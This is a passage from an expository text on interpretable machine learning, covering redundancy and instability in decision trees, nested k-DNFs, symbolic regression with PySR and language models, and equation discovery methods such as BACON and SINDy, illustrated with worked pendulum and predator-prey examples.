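Redundant paths are common. On average, they made up 32.1% of the paths in the trees from IAI and 46.9% in those from ITI, and in some trees they made up over 85%. One IAI tree rates cars with 96% accuracy. Of its 22 paths, 86% are redundant, and those paths apply to 89% of all possible cars. Izza and colleagues also checked 24 trees printed in textbooks, surveys and other publications, and every one had at least one redundant path.

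Very deep trees are worse. In an ITI tree for thyroid disease, one path is 40 questions long, although five or six variables are enough to determine its prediction. Part of this gap is less serious because ITI's trees often test the same variable several times along a path. A reader can merge "over 40", "over 50" and "over 55" into one question, even though they count as three.

Optimal trees have the same problem. Izza and colleagues examined published optimal sparse trees and found that between 55% and 75% of the paths had redundant conditions. One of these trees, built by a program called OSDT, predicts whether x has won a finished game of noughts and crosses. One of its paths predicts a win if x is in the bottom right and top right but not in the centre, top left or bottom left. The first two conditions are sufficient, because the tree predicts a win whatever is in the other three squares.

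Izza and colleagues prove that for some rules every correct tree has a redundant path, so the redundancy does not always come from the algorithm that builds the tree. Take an alarm that sounds if any of ten sensors is triggered. Whichever sensor the tree checks first, a "yes" means the alarm sounds, and a "no" leaves the same problem with nine sensors. The tree must therefore contain a path with nine "no" answers and a final "yes", and on this path the last sensor checked is enough to explain the alarm. With m sensors, the path is m times as long as the explanation.

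Izza and colleagues conclude that trees ought not to count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. That seems right about the paths, but it depends on what the reader wants to know. A path with redundant conditions is still true of the model, and the reader can still use it to trace a prediction from start to finish. It misleads her if she assumes that every condition is relevant. Izza and colleagues point out that a doctor could be distracted from the symptoms that matter. Trees are more helpful to a reader who wants to know what would change a prediction. Izza and colleagues prove that every minimal set of changes corresponds to a path that ends in a different prediction, so there can't be more of these sets than there are such paths. For the message above, either making it long or making its author unknown would change the prediction.

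A tree may be unreadable even if it has no redundant paths. IAI produced a 61-path tree for recognising handwritten digits, and none of the paths were redundant. Its inputs are the coordinates of a pen at successive points, so few readers could say what a path through the tree describes.

### Repeated subtrees

Another weakness of the noughts-and-crosses tree is that it uses seven questions to express a rule that mentions only five squares. The tree predicts a win if x has the centre, or has at least one corner on each diagonal.

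The extra questions come from the second half of the rule. If x is not in the centre, the tree tests the top left corner. If x is there, one diagonal is covered, and the tree tests the other diagonal at the bottom left and then, if necessary, the top right. If x is not in the top left, the tree tests the bottom right. If x is there, the same diagonal is covered, and the tree needs the same two questions about the other one. Only one route leads to each question in a tree, so the two groups of games can't share a single copy of these questions, and the same subtree appears twice.

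Here the copy adds only two questions, but the number of added questions multiplies when a rule has several parts like this. The reader also has to notice that the two subtrees are identical before she can find the simple rule about diagonals. Repetition can hurt accuracy as well. The algorithm grows each copy from only some of the cases, so chance differences between the two groups may lead it to choose different questions for the same sub-problem. The reader will then see two different rules and may look for a reason that doesn't exist.

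### Small changes in the data

A small change in the data can also change a tree a great deal. For the ten patients, "over 65?" was the first question because its impurity was 0.32, against 0.375 for "lives alone?". Suppose the hospital now discovers that one of the patients who didn't return, recorded as living alone, lives with her daughter. Of the seven patients who live alone, five returned, and none of the other three did. The impurity for "lives alone?" falls to about 0.29, so it replaces "over 65?" as the first question in the tree.

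Correcting one entry for one patient changed the first question, so the two groups below it now contain different patients. The algorithm may choose different questions for those groups too, and the whole tree may look unfamiliar. A doctor who had learned from the old tree that age comes first would reasonably ask what had happened. The explanation is that the two candidates for the first question were nearly tied.

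A single entry matters less with more data, but near-ties remain. McTavish and colleagues counted thousands of different functions that score almost as well as the best tree on the re-arrest data. An exact search does not solve this problem, because it returns the tree with the best score even if the margin is tiny and another would have scored best on a slightly different sample.

One response is to look at every tree whose score is within a chosen margin of the best, a group called the Rashomon set. Babbar and colleagues extend SPLIT to approximate this set quickly. If nearly every tree in it uses age, the reader can be fairly confident that age matters for predicting the outcome. But she loses some of the simplicity that made a tree attractive, because she now has to interpret a summary of many trees instead of reading the model itself.

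### Short explanations without a tree

In a decision tree of depth k, every prediction is guaranteed to have a sufficient reason with at most k conditions, because no path has more than that. In *Interpretable DNFs*, Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) define interpretability as this guarantee and ask whether any other models provide it. Linear models do not, as the explanation with 250 inputs showed, and neither do neural networks.

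Their alternative is a kind of DNF (disjunctive normal form). A DNF is a list of terms joined by "or", where each term is a list of conditions joined by "and", as in "(a and b) or (c and d)". In a k-DNF, no term has more than k conditions. This keeps the explanation of a "yes" short, because any true term is a sufficient reason, but a "no" can still need a long explanation because every term must fail. If the rule has 50 terms with no conditions in common, the explanation needs a failed condition from each.

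A nested k-DNF avoids this by restricting which conditions can appear together in a term. The conditions are arranged in a grid with k rows and k columns. A term can combine up to k conditions from different rows, but within each row it uses, it must start at the left and not skip any. With the rows (a, b) and (c, d), "a and b" and "a and c" are allowed, but "b and c" is not, because it uses b without a.

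The leftmost false condition in each row that has one is enough to explain a "no". Every term has failed, so each term contains a false condition. Since terms can't skip conditions in a row, the term must also contain the leftmost false condition in that row. At most k conditions, one per row, therefore rule out every term. For "(a and b) or (c and d)", a "no" always has a reason with two conditions, such as "not a and not d".

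Depth-k trees and nested k-DNFs guarantee the same maximum explanation length, but they cover different rules. The rule "(a and b) or (c and d)" is a nested 2-DNF, while CART needed a tree of depth 4 to reproduce it. A depth-k tree can involve up to 2ᵏ − 1 variables, and a nested k-DNF at most k². Neither class covers every rule whose results have short explanations. If a committee of five decides by majority, three votes always suffice to explain the result, but a tree may have to check all five votes, and no nested 3-DNF can express the rule.

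Cooper and colleagues also prove that if every prediction of a yes/no model with yes/no inputs has a reason of at most k conditions, the model can be written with at most kᵏ terms, however many inputs it has. For k = 3, the limit is 27 terms for "yes" and another 27 for "no". A guarantee of short explanations therefore also limits the size of the whole model, but this limit is only useful for small k. At k = 6 it is already 46,656 terms, too high to guarantee that a person could read the model.

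They tested nested k-DNFs against CART trees of depth k on eleven datasets, with k from 2 to 6, and describe the accuracy of the two as comparable overall. The results for k = 6 give an idea of how much this varied:

| Dataset | Tree accuracy | Nested k-DNF accuracy | Leaves in tree | Terms in nested k-DNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 77.4% | 79.6% | 43.4 | 5.8 |
| Re-arrest (COMPAS) | 67.0% | 66.5% | 51.4 | 6.4 |
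| Banknotes | 99.0% | 90.0% | 27.2 | 2.6 |
| Noughts and crosses | 92.3% | 77.6% | 33.8 | 15.0 |

"Comparable" is a fair description for k = 2, where the trees were more accurate on five datasets, the nested k-DNFs were more accurate on four, and the two tied on the other two. By k = 6, the trees were more accurate on nine of the eleven. Cooper and colleagues also tried learning the rule for the opposite outcome, which raised the accuracy on a dataset of cars from 83% to 92%, still slightly below the tree.

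The difference in size is striking, particularly for the re-arrest data, where about six terms did almost as well as 51 leaves. Comparing these counts somewhat overstates the advantage of nested k-DNFs, because the leaves cover both outcomes and the terms cover only "yes". To confirm a "no", a reader must check that every term fails, whereas a tree requires following only one path. Both models were also fitted with heuristics. CART is greedy, and the program for nested k-DNFs is a simple first attempt whose accuracy varied from run to run. Cooper and colleagues suggest comparing optimal versions of both, which would show whether the trees' lead at k = 6 comes from the model class or the algorithm.

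## Symbolic regression: a free search over formulas

In symbolic regression, the user supplies data and a list of operators, such as +, × and √, and the program searches for both the form of a formula and its constants. A formula can follow a smooth curve, which a decision tree can only approximate in steps because it makes the same prediction for every case in a leaf.

Suppose a student times three pendulums with lengths of 0.25, 1 and 4 metres, and finds that they take about 1.00, 2.01 and 4.01 seconds to swing there and back. Let L be the length and T the time. The formula T = 2.006·√L is within 0.01 seconds of all three measurements. The straight line with the smallest squared error, T = 1.00 + 0.76·L, misses the middle measurement by 0.24 seconds.

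### Formulas as trees

Most programs store a formula as an expression tree. Every operator, variable and constant is a node, and branches connect each operator to whatever it acts on. In 2.006·√L, the top node is ×, which has branches to 2.006 and √, and √ has a branch to L. To calculate T, the program works up from the ends of the branches. Every case uses the whole tree, unlike in a decision tree, where each case follows a single path.

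The usual measure of a formula's size is its number of nodes. The square-root formula has four (×, 2.006, √ and L) and the line has five (+, 1.00, ×, 0.76 and L), so the square-root formula, which is more accurate, is also shorter.

This depends on which operators the user provided. If the list includes powers but not square roots, the program has to write √L as L^0.5, which takes three nodes instead of two and makes the formula as long as the line. With only +, −, × and ÷, no formula of any length equals √L, and the search can only approximate it.

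The node count also depends on convention. *SymbolNet* (2024) counts 17 nodes in c₁·tanh(c₂x₂²) + c₃x₂x₄·sin(c₄x₃), using a single × to join all four factors of the second term. If each × can join only two factors, the same formula has 19 nodes.

Counting nodes treats all operators as equally easy to read. PySR, a free program that scientists in many fields use, does this by default but lets the user set a different complexity for each operator. Its developer argues in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) that the simplest formula is the one its user finds easiest to interpret. His example is the dilogarithm, a special function that is common in particle physics but would look very odd to someone who studies fluids.

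Other measures penalise nesting, where one operator acts on the result of another. Aldeia's doctoral thesis, *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025), describes one that multiplies each operator's weight by the sum of its arguments' scores. In one of the thesis's experiments, + and constants have weight 2, × has weight 3 and √ has weight 4. If a variable also has weight 2, the line scores 2 × (2 + 3 × (2 + 2)) = 28, and the square-root formula scores 3 × (2 + 4 × 2) = 30. So two reasonable measures rank even these tiny formulas differently by simplicity.

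### How genetic programming searches

There are far too many formulas to try them all. *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) gives the number of binary trees with n nodes as (2n)! / ((n + 1)! n!). That is 16,796 trees for ten nodes and over 6.5 billion for twenty, before assigning operators and variables to the nodes. The longest formula in one popular set of physics equations has 40 nodes. According to *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026), there are about 1.4 × 10³² ways to label that tree, even with its shape fixed. Finding the best formula is also NP-hard, so it is at least as difficult in theory as finding the best decision tree.

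Many programs therefore use genetic programming, which John Koza popularised in 1992. It keeps a large population of formulas and repeatedly makes random changes to the better ones, loosely imitating evolution.

PySR works this way. With the default settings in Cranmer's paper, it starts with 40 separate populations, each with 1,000 random formulas of three nodes, such as 3.2 + L. To choose a formula to change, it draws twelve at random from one population and ranks them by accuracy, with a penalty for sizes that have recently been common. It selects the top formula with 90% probability. Otherwise, it drops that formula and gives the next one the same chance.

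The program then copies the winner and makes a random change, called a mutation, to the copy. It may swap one operator for another, alter a constant, insert a node or delete a branch. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population instead of the worst, which helps keep the population from settling on one type of formula too early. About 1% of the time, PySR instead uses crossover, in which two winners exchange branches. For example, if 0.6 + L and 3·√L exchange L and √L, the results are 0.6 + √L and 3·L.

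Constants make the search harder. Suppose the search has reached 1.07·L, the best multiple of L for the three pendulums, which is wrong by up to 0.94 seconds. A mutation then inserts a square root to make 1.07·√L. This is the right form, but the largest error rises to 1.87 seconds because 1.07 was the best constant for the old form. A program that scored the formula at this point would probably discard it.

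Early genetic programming had this problem because it left the constants to chance. PySR deals with it in two ways. It sometimes keeps a mutation that makes a formula worse, especially near the start of a round. After each round, which can include 300,000 mutations, it also uses a standard numerical method to find better constants for every formula. That would change 1.07·√L into 2.006·√L if the formula survived the round.

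PySR also waits until the end of a round before it simplifies most formulas. It could reduce x·x − x·x to 0 immediately, but if it waits, a mutation might turn one x into y and produce x·x − x·y, which would be hard to reach from 0. Between rounds, some formulas move from one population to another.

### Choosing from the Pareto front

Throughout the search, PySR records the most accurate formula it has found at each size. It can then show the user the Pareto front, which consists of the formulas for which no other formula found is both simpler and more accurate. These are five candidates for the pendulum data:

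| Formula for T | Nodes | Largest error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 1.01 |
| L + 0.59 | 3 | 0.58 |
| 2.006·√L | 4 | 0.004 |
| 1.00 + 0.76·L | 5 | 0.24 |
| 0.618 + L·(1.573 − 0.181·L) | 9 | 0 |

The straight line is not on the front because the square-root formula is both shorter and more accurate. The other four are on the front if these are the only candidates. The last formula has three constants and only three points to fit, so it can pass exactly through all of them (the table shows its constants rounded).

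The last formula is the most accurate on these data, but it predicts that a nine-metre pendulum takes about 0.1 seconds to swing there and back, and that a ten-metre pendulum takes a negative amount of time. The square-root formula gives 6.02 seconds for nine metres, which is correct for small swings.

The student could choose 2.006·√L without knowing this, because the fourth node reduces the error by a factor of more than 100 and the next five hardly reduce it. PySR can also make the choice automatically by weighing size against error. Noisy data often don't show such a clear drop, and then it helps if the reader can look at several formulas and judge which makes sense.

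### Using units and symmetries

PySR's search can include L + 0.59, even though adding a number to a length in metres doesn't give a time in seconds. AI Feynman, a program that Udrescu and Tegmark introduced in 2020, uses units to rule out such formulas before the search begins. If the student also records the mass of each pendulum and the strength of gravity, g, in metres per second squared, the only product of powers of these quantities that gives seconds is √(L/g). Mass cannot appear because no other quantity could cancel the kilograms. The search then only has to find the number in front, 2π.

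AI Feynman also looks for symmetries. It trains a neural network on the data and then checks, for instance, whether the network's output stays the same when two inputs rise by the same amount. If so, only the difference between them matters, and the program can replace the two inputs with that difference. This makes the remaining formula shorter and much easier to find by trying possibilities.

Cranmer points out that the method searches over operators, integers and variables, which give a finite number of formulas up to any given size. Allowing arbitrary constants would make the number infinite. The student's original table doesn't include g, so the program would have to find 2.006 with a search that wasn't designed for such numbers. The neural network also needs a lot of data. Aldeia notes that its developers used up to a million examples, but the student has only three. Equation discovery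 uses prior knowledge in another way, by listing the permitted terms in advance.

### What a formula offers the reader

A formula can describe a smooth relationship compactly. A decision tree with one leaf for each pendulum would predict 4.01 seconds for every pendulum longer than four metres. The formula 2.006·√L predicts a different time for each length, and readers can put it into words as the rule that quadrupling a pendulum's length doubles its period.

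Formulas are also good at expressing interactions. In Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two masses is G·m₁·m₂/r², so the effect of each mass depends on the other mass and on the distance between them. According to Räz, interactions make a model harder to interpret, and a decision tree would need many leaves to approximate this law. Yet the formula takes up less than a line, and students learn to read it in school physics.

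The reader can also see what a formula will do beyond the data. A good example comes from SRBench, a shared set of tests for symbolic regression programs, which Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, updated and expanded. One of its datasets gives the distances of six planets from the Sun and the time each takes to go round it. Kepler found that this time is proportional to a^1.5, where a is the distance. The closest formula that any program produced was

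1.98·tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78,

with both quantities rescaled. It has only ten nodes and fits almost perfectly. But tanh never rises above 1, so the formula never gives a time above 2.76 in the rescaled units, however far away the planet is. Kepler's law has no such limit. A reader who knows the shape of tanh can see this mistake at once, while a neural network with the same flaw might go unnoticed until someone tested it on a distant planet.

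### What a formula leaves unexplained

*Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2022), a review of the field, treats a model as interpretable if it is expressed as a mathematical equation. This seems too generous. Another SRBench dataset concerns the light that hydrogen emits, for which the Rydberg formula gives 1/λ = R·(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²). Here λ is the wavelength, R is a constant, and n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers that label two energy levels of the atom. The closest result from any program was

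1.01·e^(0.1·e^(1.73n₁ − 1.31n₂)) − e^(−0.69n₁).

It also fits almost perfectly, but it contains an exponential inside an exponential, and a physicist could probably learn little from it. Aldeia uses this formula to show why programs should discourage nested operations. *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data* (2012) likewise found that readers rated longer and more nested expressions as harder to interpret.

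The hydrogen formula has 21 nodes. The accepted equations in these tests generally have fewer than 20, so Aldeia asks whether programs should search only among small and medium-sized formulas. On a second group of datasets, most programs produced formulas with fewer than 50 nodes, but some often produced ones with 50 to 100. A limit of 20 nodes would exclude these larger formulas but still allow the formula for the planets.

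A short formula can still contain an unexplained constant. In the pendulum formula, 2.006 is 2π/√g, but g doesn't appear because it was the same for all three pendulums. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the constant would be about 4.9. The student can't tell from the formula that the constant depends on gravity. She can only discover this if she already suspects that gravity matters, or if she measures her pendulums somewhere with different gravity.

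Formulas also tend to grow during the search without becoming more accurate, which researchers call bloat. A mutation may add a part that cancels out or hardly affects the result, and the formula survives because it is still about as accurate as before. Aldeia tested a remedy that replaces each part of a formula with the smallest part found so far that gives nearly the same values on the training data. Most of the parts it could replace behaved like a single constant or input.

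Across six datasets, this reduced the error on new data by about 20%, but the final formulas were not significantly shorter. Aldeia suspects that the search used the freed space to add more useful parts. Users who want short formulas are therefore better off setting a maximum size, as PySR allows. They can't rely on simplifying the formulas afterwards, because no algorithm can find the simplest form of every expression (*Deducing Closed-Form Expressions for Bright-Solitons in Strongly Magnetized Plasmas*, 2025).

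### How often programs find the right formula

A program that fits the data well may still have found the wrong formula, so researchers also test whether it can recover a known one. Cranmer chose nine laws that scientists originally found from measurements, including Kepler's law and Newton's law of gravitation. Some of the data were the historical measurements, and he generated the rest from the laws and added noise. He ran six programs five times on each law, with up to an hour per run, and checked each Pareto front by eye for the correct formula.

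With five runs per law, PySR found seven of the nine laws every time but never found the Rydberg formula or Planck's law of radiation, for a total of 35 successes in 45 runs. DSR had 22 successes, Operon had nine and QLattice had five. The other two programs, both based on neural networks, had none.

Cranmer acknowledges that he knows how to run PySR, his own program, better than the others. This probably matters a lot for DSR, because 17 of its runs produced no usable formula. It found the right law in 22 of the remaining 28, about the same success rate as PySR's.

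The SRBench results are much less encouraging. Aldeia and colleagues ran 25 programs, including PySR, 30 times on each of 24 datasets. Twelve of the datasets came from physics and astronomy, and most of these had an accepted equation to compare against. Only one program, ITEA, recovered any of these equations. It found Leavitt's law, which relates the brightness of certain stars to the logarithm of the time they take to pulse. Several of the wrong formulas, including those for the planets and for hydrogen, had an R² that rounded to 1.00. R² measures fit, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

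PySR found Kepler's law every time in Cranmer's test and never in SRBench. One likely reason is that Cranmer accepted the correct law anywhere on the Pareto front, while SRBench took a single formula from each run. SRBench also standardised the data, which normally means subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so a short law such as a^1.5 needs several extra constants. Cranmer's runs also had eight processor cores, while those in SRBench had one. The low recovery rate in SRBench is therefore partly a result of how the test was set up, although a scientist with a new problem wouldn't know which formula on the front to look for either.

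The other twelve SRBench datasets have no known equation, so they test only a formula's accuracy and size. No program was best on all of them. Aldeia ranks the programs on both measures in the version of the results in his thesis. The two with the best average rank for accuracy, EQL and PS-Tree, came 20th and 24th for shortness. Only one program, Rils-Rols, was in the top ten for both. Most of the best performers had a separate step for fitting constants, which supports the lesson of the pendulum example.

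Newer studies also mostly report accuracy and size. *GESR* (2026) introduces a program that produced shorter formulas than most of its rivals, compared only on problems where every program had an R² above 0.999. *Turning Time Series into Algebraic Equations* (Panja, Younes and Chakraborty, 2026) applies PySR and a neural method to 132 simulated chaotic systems, and reports that the resulting formulas predicted the next value about as well as deep learning models did. Neither result shows that the formulas were correct, and predicting one step ahead is a fairly easy test because even a chaotic system changes little in a short time.

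### Formulas from language models

Random mutations don't use what scientists already know. A language model has been trained on many equations and may be able to suggest changes that a person would consider. Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues introduced LLM-SR in 2024 to use a language model in this way. The model receives a description of the problem and its variables, then writes a candidate equation as a short computer program with blanks for the constants. A numerical method fills in the blanks, and the best candidates are added to the model's instructions as examples to improve on.

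LaSR, which Grayeli, Sehgal and colleagues introduced in the same year, adds a language model to PySR. The model describes in words what successful formulas have in common, for instance that they contain a power law. It stores these descriptions in a library, combines them into new ones and uses them to suggest further formulas. Most of the search still consists of ordinary mutation and crossover. The descriptions might help a reader see which features the search favored, but they don't label the parts of the final formula, so the reader still has to work out what each term and constant means.

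These systems are hard to test fairly because the answer may already be in the language model's training data. If the student asks for the period of a pendulum as a function of its length and gravity, the model can reproduce 2π√(L/g) without using her measurements. A test based on textbook equations would count this as a discovery. The same system could fail on a problem whose equation nobody has written down, which is the kind of problem scientists want to solve.

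Aldeia also worries that a language model's suggestions will favour patterns from its training data, whereas random changes can lead to a formula unlike any before it. One of the neural programs in Cranmer's test gives some support to this concern. Its developers had trained it on billions of artificial formulas, and it didn't recover a single historical law. But it learned only from formulas and numbers, so its failure is weak evidence about models trained on physics books.

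Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) designed *LLM-SRBench* to make recalling known formulas less useful. Its 239 problems come from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. Some rearrange a known equation into an unfamiliar form, for instance by solving it for a different variable. Others add invented but plausible terms to a known equation, so that no textbook contains the result. The best system in their study found a formula equivalent to the correct one in 31.5% of cases. The study used language models from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

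## Equation discovery: equations assembled from known terms

In its narrower sense, equation discovery builds equations only from parts that a person has listed in advance. A reader who can name every part on the list can therefore name every part of the resulting equation.

The meaning of "equation discovery" varies. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, use it for methods that select terms from a library, and use "symbolic regression" for methods that explore a much larger space of functions with genetic algorithms. Camps-Valls, Gerhardus and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data*, discuss both kinds of search as symbolic regression. Toussaint and Knobbe (2025), in *EDC*, note that equation discovery is often called symbolic regression when the output is a number. Langley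 and Arvay (2017), in *Flexible Model Induction through Heuristic Process Discovery*, use "equation discovery" in almost the opposite sense to Rowan and Doostan, for a search that needs little prior knowledge, and contrast it with methods that assemble models from known processes.

### From trends in data to grammars

BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley and his colleagues developed from the late 1970s, needed very little prior knowledge. If one quantity rose while another fell, it considered their product, and if both rose together, it considered their ratio. When a quantity stayed constant across the data, BACON proposed that as a law.

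Suppose the program BACON has measurements of a gas in a sealed cylinder. At one temperature, halving the volume V doubles the pressure P, so BACON tries PV and finds that it is constant. At a higher temperature, PV is again constant but larger. Since PV rises with the temperature T, BACON tries PV/T, which is the same in every experiment if T is measured from absolute zero. This is the ideal gas law for a fixed amount of gas. Langley's *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* reports that the program also rediscovered versions of Ohm's law, Coulomb's law and several others.

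As an intermediate step, BACON treats PV as a single quantity, although nobody supplied or named it. The reader has to work out what it means, much as she had to work out that p1 meant "parent" in the grandparent program.

Later systems narrowed the search by giving the program a grammar. As Bridewell and Langley (2010) recount in *Two Kinds of Knowledge in Scientific Discovery*, Todorovski and Džeroski treated equations as sentences, and their program Lagramge considered only those that its grammar allowed. Toussaint and Knobbe use a grammar of this kind that is short enough to give in full:

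- An equation is either a constant or another equation plus a block.
- A block is a constant multiplied by a variable, by a product of two variables, or by the exponential of a constant times a variable.

Adding two terms to a constant can produce c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂e^(c₃x₂), but adding more terms can't produce a fraction such as x₁/x₂ unless an expert supplies a rule for it.

A grammar restricts the form of an equation without giving its terms any meaning. Bridewell and Langley also admit that the notation was unfamiliar to the scientists it was meant for. Lagramge worked on one equation at a time, so for a territory with rabbits and foxes it could produce a model in which the foxes multiply by eating rabbits while the rabbit population grows unchecked.

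### Models made of named processes

Researchers next gave programs whole processes instead of terms. In *Inducing Process Models from Continuous Data*, Langley et al. argued that programs should express what they learn as processes with equations attached, because scientists and engineers already use that notation.

Bridewell and Langley give a small example. Let x be the number of rabbits in hundreds, y the number of foxes, and time run in years (the units are added here). The model has three processes:

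- growth, which adds 2.5x to the rabbits each year
- death, which removes 1.2y foxes
- predation, which removes 0.1xy from the rabbits and adds 0.3 × 0.1xy foxes

Adding up the effects on each species gives two equations, where dx/dt is the rate at which x changes:

dx/dt = 2.5x − 0.1xy

dy/dt = 0.03xy − 1.2y

These are the Lotka–Volterra equations, and the first has the same form as the earlier equation for N prey and P predators. The 0.3 is the efficiency of predation, meaning about 330 eaten rabbits support one new fox.

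The program IPM builds such models from a library of generic processes. The library's entry for predation applies to any predator and any prey, with an efficiency between 0.001 and 0.8. IPM assigns the species in the data to these roles, chooses a set of processes and fits their parameters. Because predation always adds a term to both the predator's equation and the prey's, the program can't produce a model in which foxes eat rabbits without reducing the number of rabbits.

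It could still propose implausible models. One task was to predict the water level in Ringkøbing Fjord in Denmark from the wind, the level of the open sea, the inflow of fresh water and the number of open gates. A library of 16 processes allowed over 65,000 model structures. Ruling out certain combinations of wind processes left 1,280. The best of these had an R² of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for a model that Lagramge had found in a larger space of equations, so the restriction barely reduced the fit.

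An early version of a successor, SC-IPM, let users require, for example, exactly one growth process per species. On data from a microscopic predator and its prey, such constraints lowered R² by more than 0.2. But every unconstrained model broke the rules that experts had supplied, either by including mutually exclusive processes or by leaving out necessary ones. Bridewell and Langley suspected that the library allowed too narrow a range for some parameters, and they say later studies supported this. On plankton data from the Ross Sea, the constraints raised R² by 0.06 to 0.16.

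These methods depend on someone having written down the right processes. Langley and Arvay tried to relax this requirement with a program that builds a missing process from a relation, such as "one organism preys on another", and a formula for its rate, such as the product of two populations. They gave it processes for growth and death but not for predation, and data on two protists, one of which feeds on the other. The program constructed a predation process and found the same model as a program that had been given one.

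A constructed process is named after the relation, but the name doesn't guarantee that the formula makes sense. In one of Langley and Arvay's simulated food chains, the rate of a process called predation is the prey population divided by the predator population, so adding predators reduces the total number of prey they eat. An ecologist would want a reason for that.

### SINDy step by step

The best-known method that uses a term library is sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), which Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015) introduced in *Discovering governing equations from data*. Its main assumption is that only a few terms matter in each equation. Because it uses terms rather than processes, the user can start with a generic list, such as all products of up to two variables.

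Suppose an ecologist has frequent counts of the rabbits and foxes above but does not know the equations. The ecologist first estimates the derivatives. If the number of rabbits rises from 5,000 to 5,025 in a hundredth of a year, x is growing at 25 per year. A similar calculation for the 20 foxes gives a growth rate of 6 per year.

The second step is to build the library of candidate terms, which here are 1, x, y, x², xy and y². When x is 50 and y is 20, these terms equal 1, 50, 20, 2,500, 1,000 and 400. SINDy looks for six coefficients that make the weighted sum of these values equal 25, the growth rate of the rabbits, and another six that make it equal 6, the growth rate of the foxes. One moment can't determine all twelve coefficients, but the same twelve have to fit every moment in the data.

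The third step is a sparse regression. An ordinary regression finds the coefficients that come closest to satisfying all these conditions at once. With slightly inaccurate data, it will usually give every term some weight, so SINDy deletes every term whose coefficient is smaller than a chosen cut-off, fits the remaining terms again, and repeats this until the selection stops changing. With a cut-off of 0.02 and invented but plausible results for the first fit, the calculation might look like this:

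| Term | Rabbits, first fit | Rabbits, final | Foxes, first fit | Foxes, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0 | −0.011 | 0 |
| x | 2.496 | 2.5 | 0.002 | 0 |
| y | −0.006 | 0 | −1.197 | −1.2 |
| x² | 0.0001 | 0 | −0.0001 | 0 |
| xy | −0.0998 | −0.1 | 0.0299 | 0.03 |
| y² | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 |

Only four of the twelve coefficients remain, and ecologists have a name for each. *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax* (2024) uses the same equations as a test. In its terms, 2.5 is the growth rate of the prey, 0.1 is how much predators reduce the prey, 1.2 is the death rate of the predators, and 0.03 is how much prey increase the predators' growth.

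SINDy did not supply these names, however. It also cannot link −0.1xy and 0.03xy, which both come from foxes eating rabbits, so the reader has to divide 0.03 by 0.1 to find the efficiency. Some of the terms it deleted would also have been readable. An ecologist would probably read a negative x² in the rabbit equation as crowding, and a positive constant as rabbits arriving from elsewhere. A negative y would be much harder to name, since it would mean that each fox kills the same number of rabbits no matter how many rabbits there are.

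### Choosing the cut-off, the data and the library

The cut-off must be chosen carefully. At 0.05, SINDy would delete the 0.03xy from the fox equation, which would then predict that the foxes die out however much food they have. The right value also depends on the units. If the ecologist counts rabbits singly instead of in hundreds, the coefficient 0.03 becomes 0.0003, which even a cut-off of 0.02 would remove. *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (2026) recommends rescaling the library terms when their sizes are very different. Brunton and colleagues suggest trying several cut-offs and choosing one near the point on the Pareto front where extra terms stop improving the fit by much.

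Real data are usually much worse than frequent, accurate counts. One well-known dataset counts the lynx and hare pelts that the Hudson's Bay Company collected each year from 1900 to 1920, which gives only 21 points. *Ensemble-SINDy*, which describes a version of the method that combines many fits, reports correctly identifying the Lotka–Volterra equations from these data. That is impressive for so few points, but "correctly" means that the equations match what ecologists expected, because nobody knows the true equations for Canada's hares and lynx.

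SINDy can return a wrong equation even when its library contains all the true terms. *AutoSINDy* (2026) tested it on the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a spring whose stiffness changes as it stretches. The library contained polynomials and trigonometric functions, and the spring's position varied only between 0.69 and 1.32. Many terms have nearly the same shape over such a short range, and SINDy returned a wrong equation that failed on new data. With only polynomials in the library, it predicted new data almost perfectly, but a user would already need some idea of the answer to know to leave out the trigonometric functions.

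*Ill-Conditioning in Dictionary-Based Dynamic-Equation Learning* (2026) reports that when SINDy misses a true term, it tends to compensate with other terms that are strongly correlated with the missing one. This pattern is consistent, and it appears on the Lotka–Volterra equations with a library of terms up to third order. A reader may not notice the error, because the wrong terms may look as plausible as the right one and the equation can still fit well.

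A missing variable is harder to compensate for. *Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology* (2025) applied SINDy to a simulated chemical reaction with three substances. SINDy recovered the equations exactly from clean data on all three, but failed when given data on only two, even with terms up to the eighth order in the library.

### When predation levels off

In the Lotka–Volterra equations, a fox with twice as many rabbits around it eats twice as many. Real foxes get full and need time to catch and eat each rabbit. Bridewell and Langley's library therefore includes a second form of predation, which levels off as prey become plentiful. With suitable numbers, it makes the rabbit equation

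dx/dt = 2.5x − 0.1xy/(1 + 0.02x).

A fox now eats about 143 rabbits a year when there are 2,000 of them, 250 when there are 5,000 and 333 when there are 10,000, and it can never eat more than 500.

The fraction is not in the library of six terms, so SINDy has to imitate it. The nearest it can get with terms that are proportional to the number of foxes is a straight line in x. Fitting a line to the fraction at five points between 2,000 and 10,000 rabbits replaces the predation term with approximately

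−1.16y − 0.023xy.

Over this range, the imitation is never wrong by more than about 20 rabbits per fox per year, and the equation still has only three simple terms. But the first of the new terms implies that every fox kills 116 rabbits a year even when there are none to kill, so the model can predict a negative number of rabbits. The second implies that foxes find rabbits less than a quarter as easily as they really do. A full regression might spread the error over other terms as well.

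The problem is worse in the fox equation, where the same imitation gives the xy term a coefficient of about 0.007, below the cut-off of 0.02. If SINDy deletes that term, the growth of the foxes no longer depends on the rabbits.

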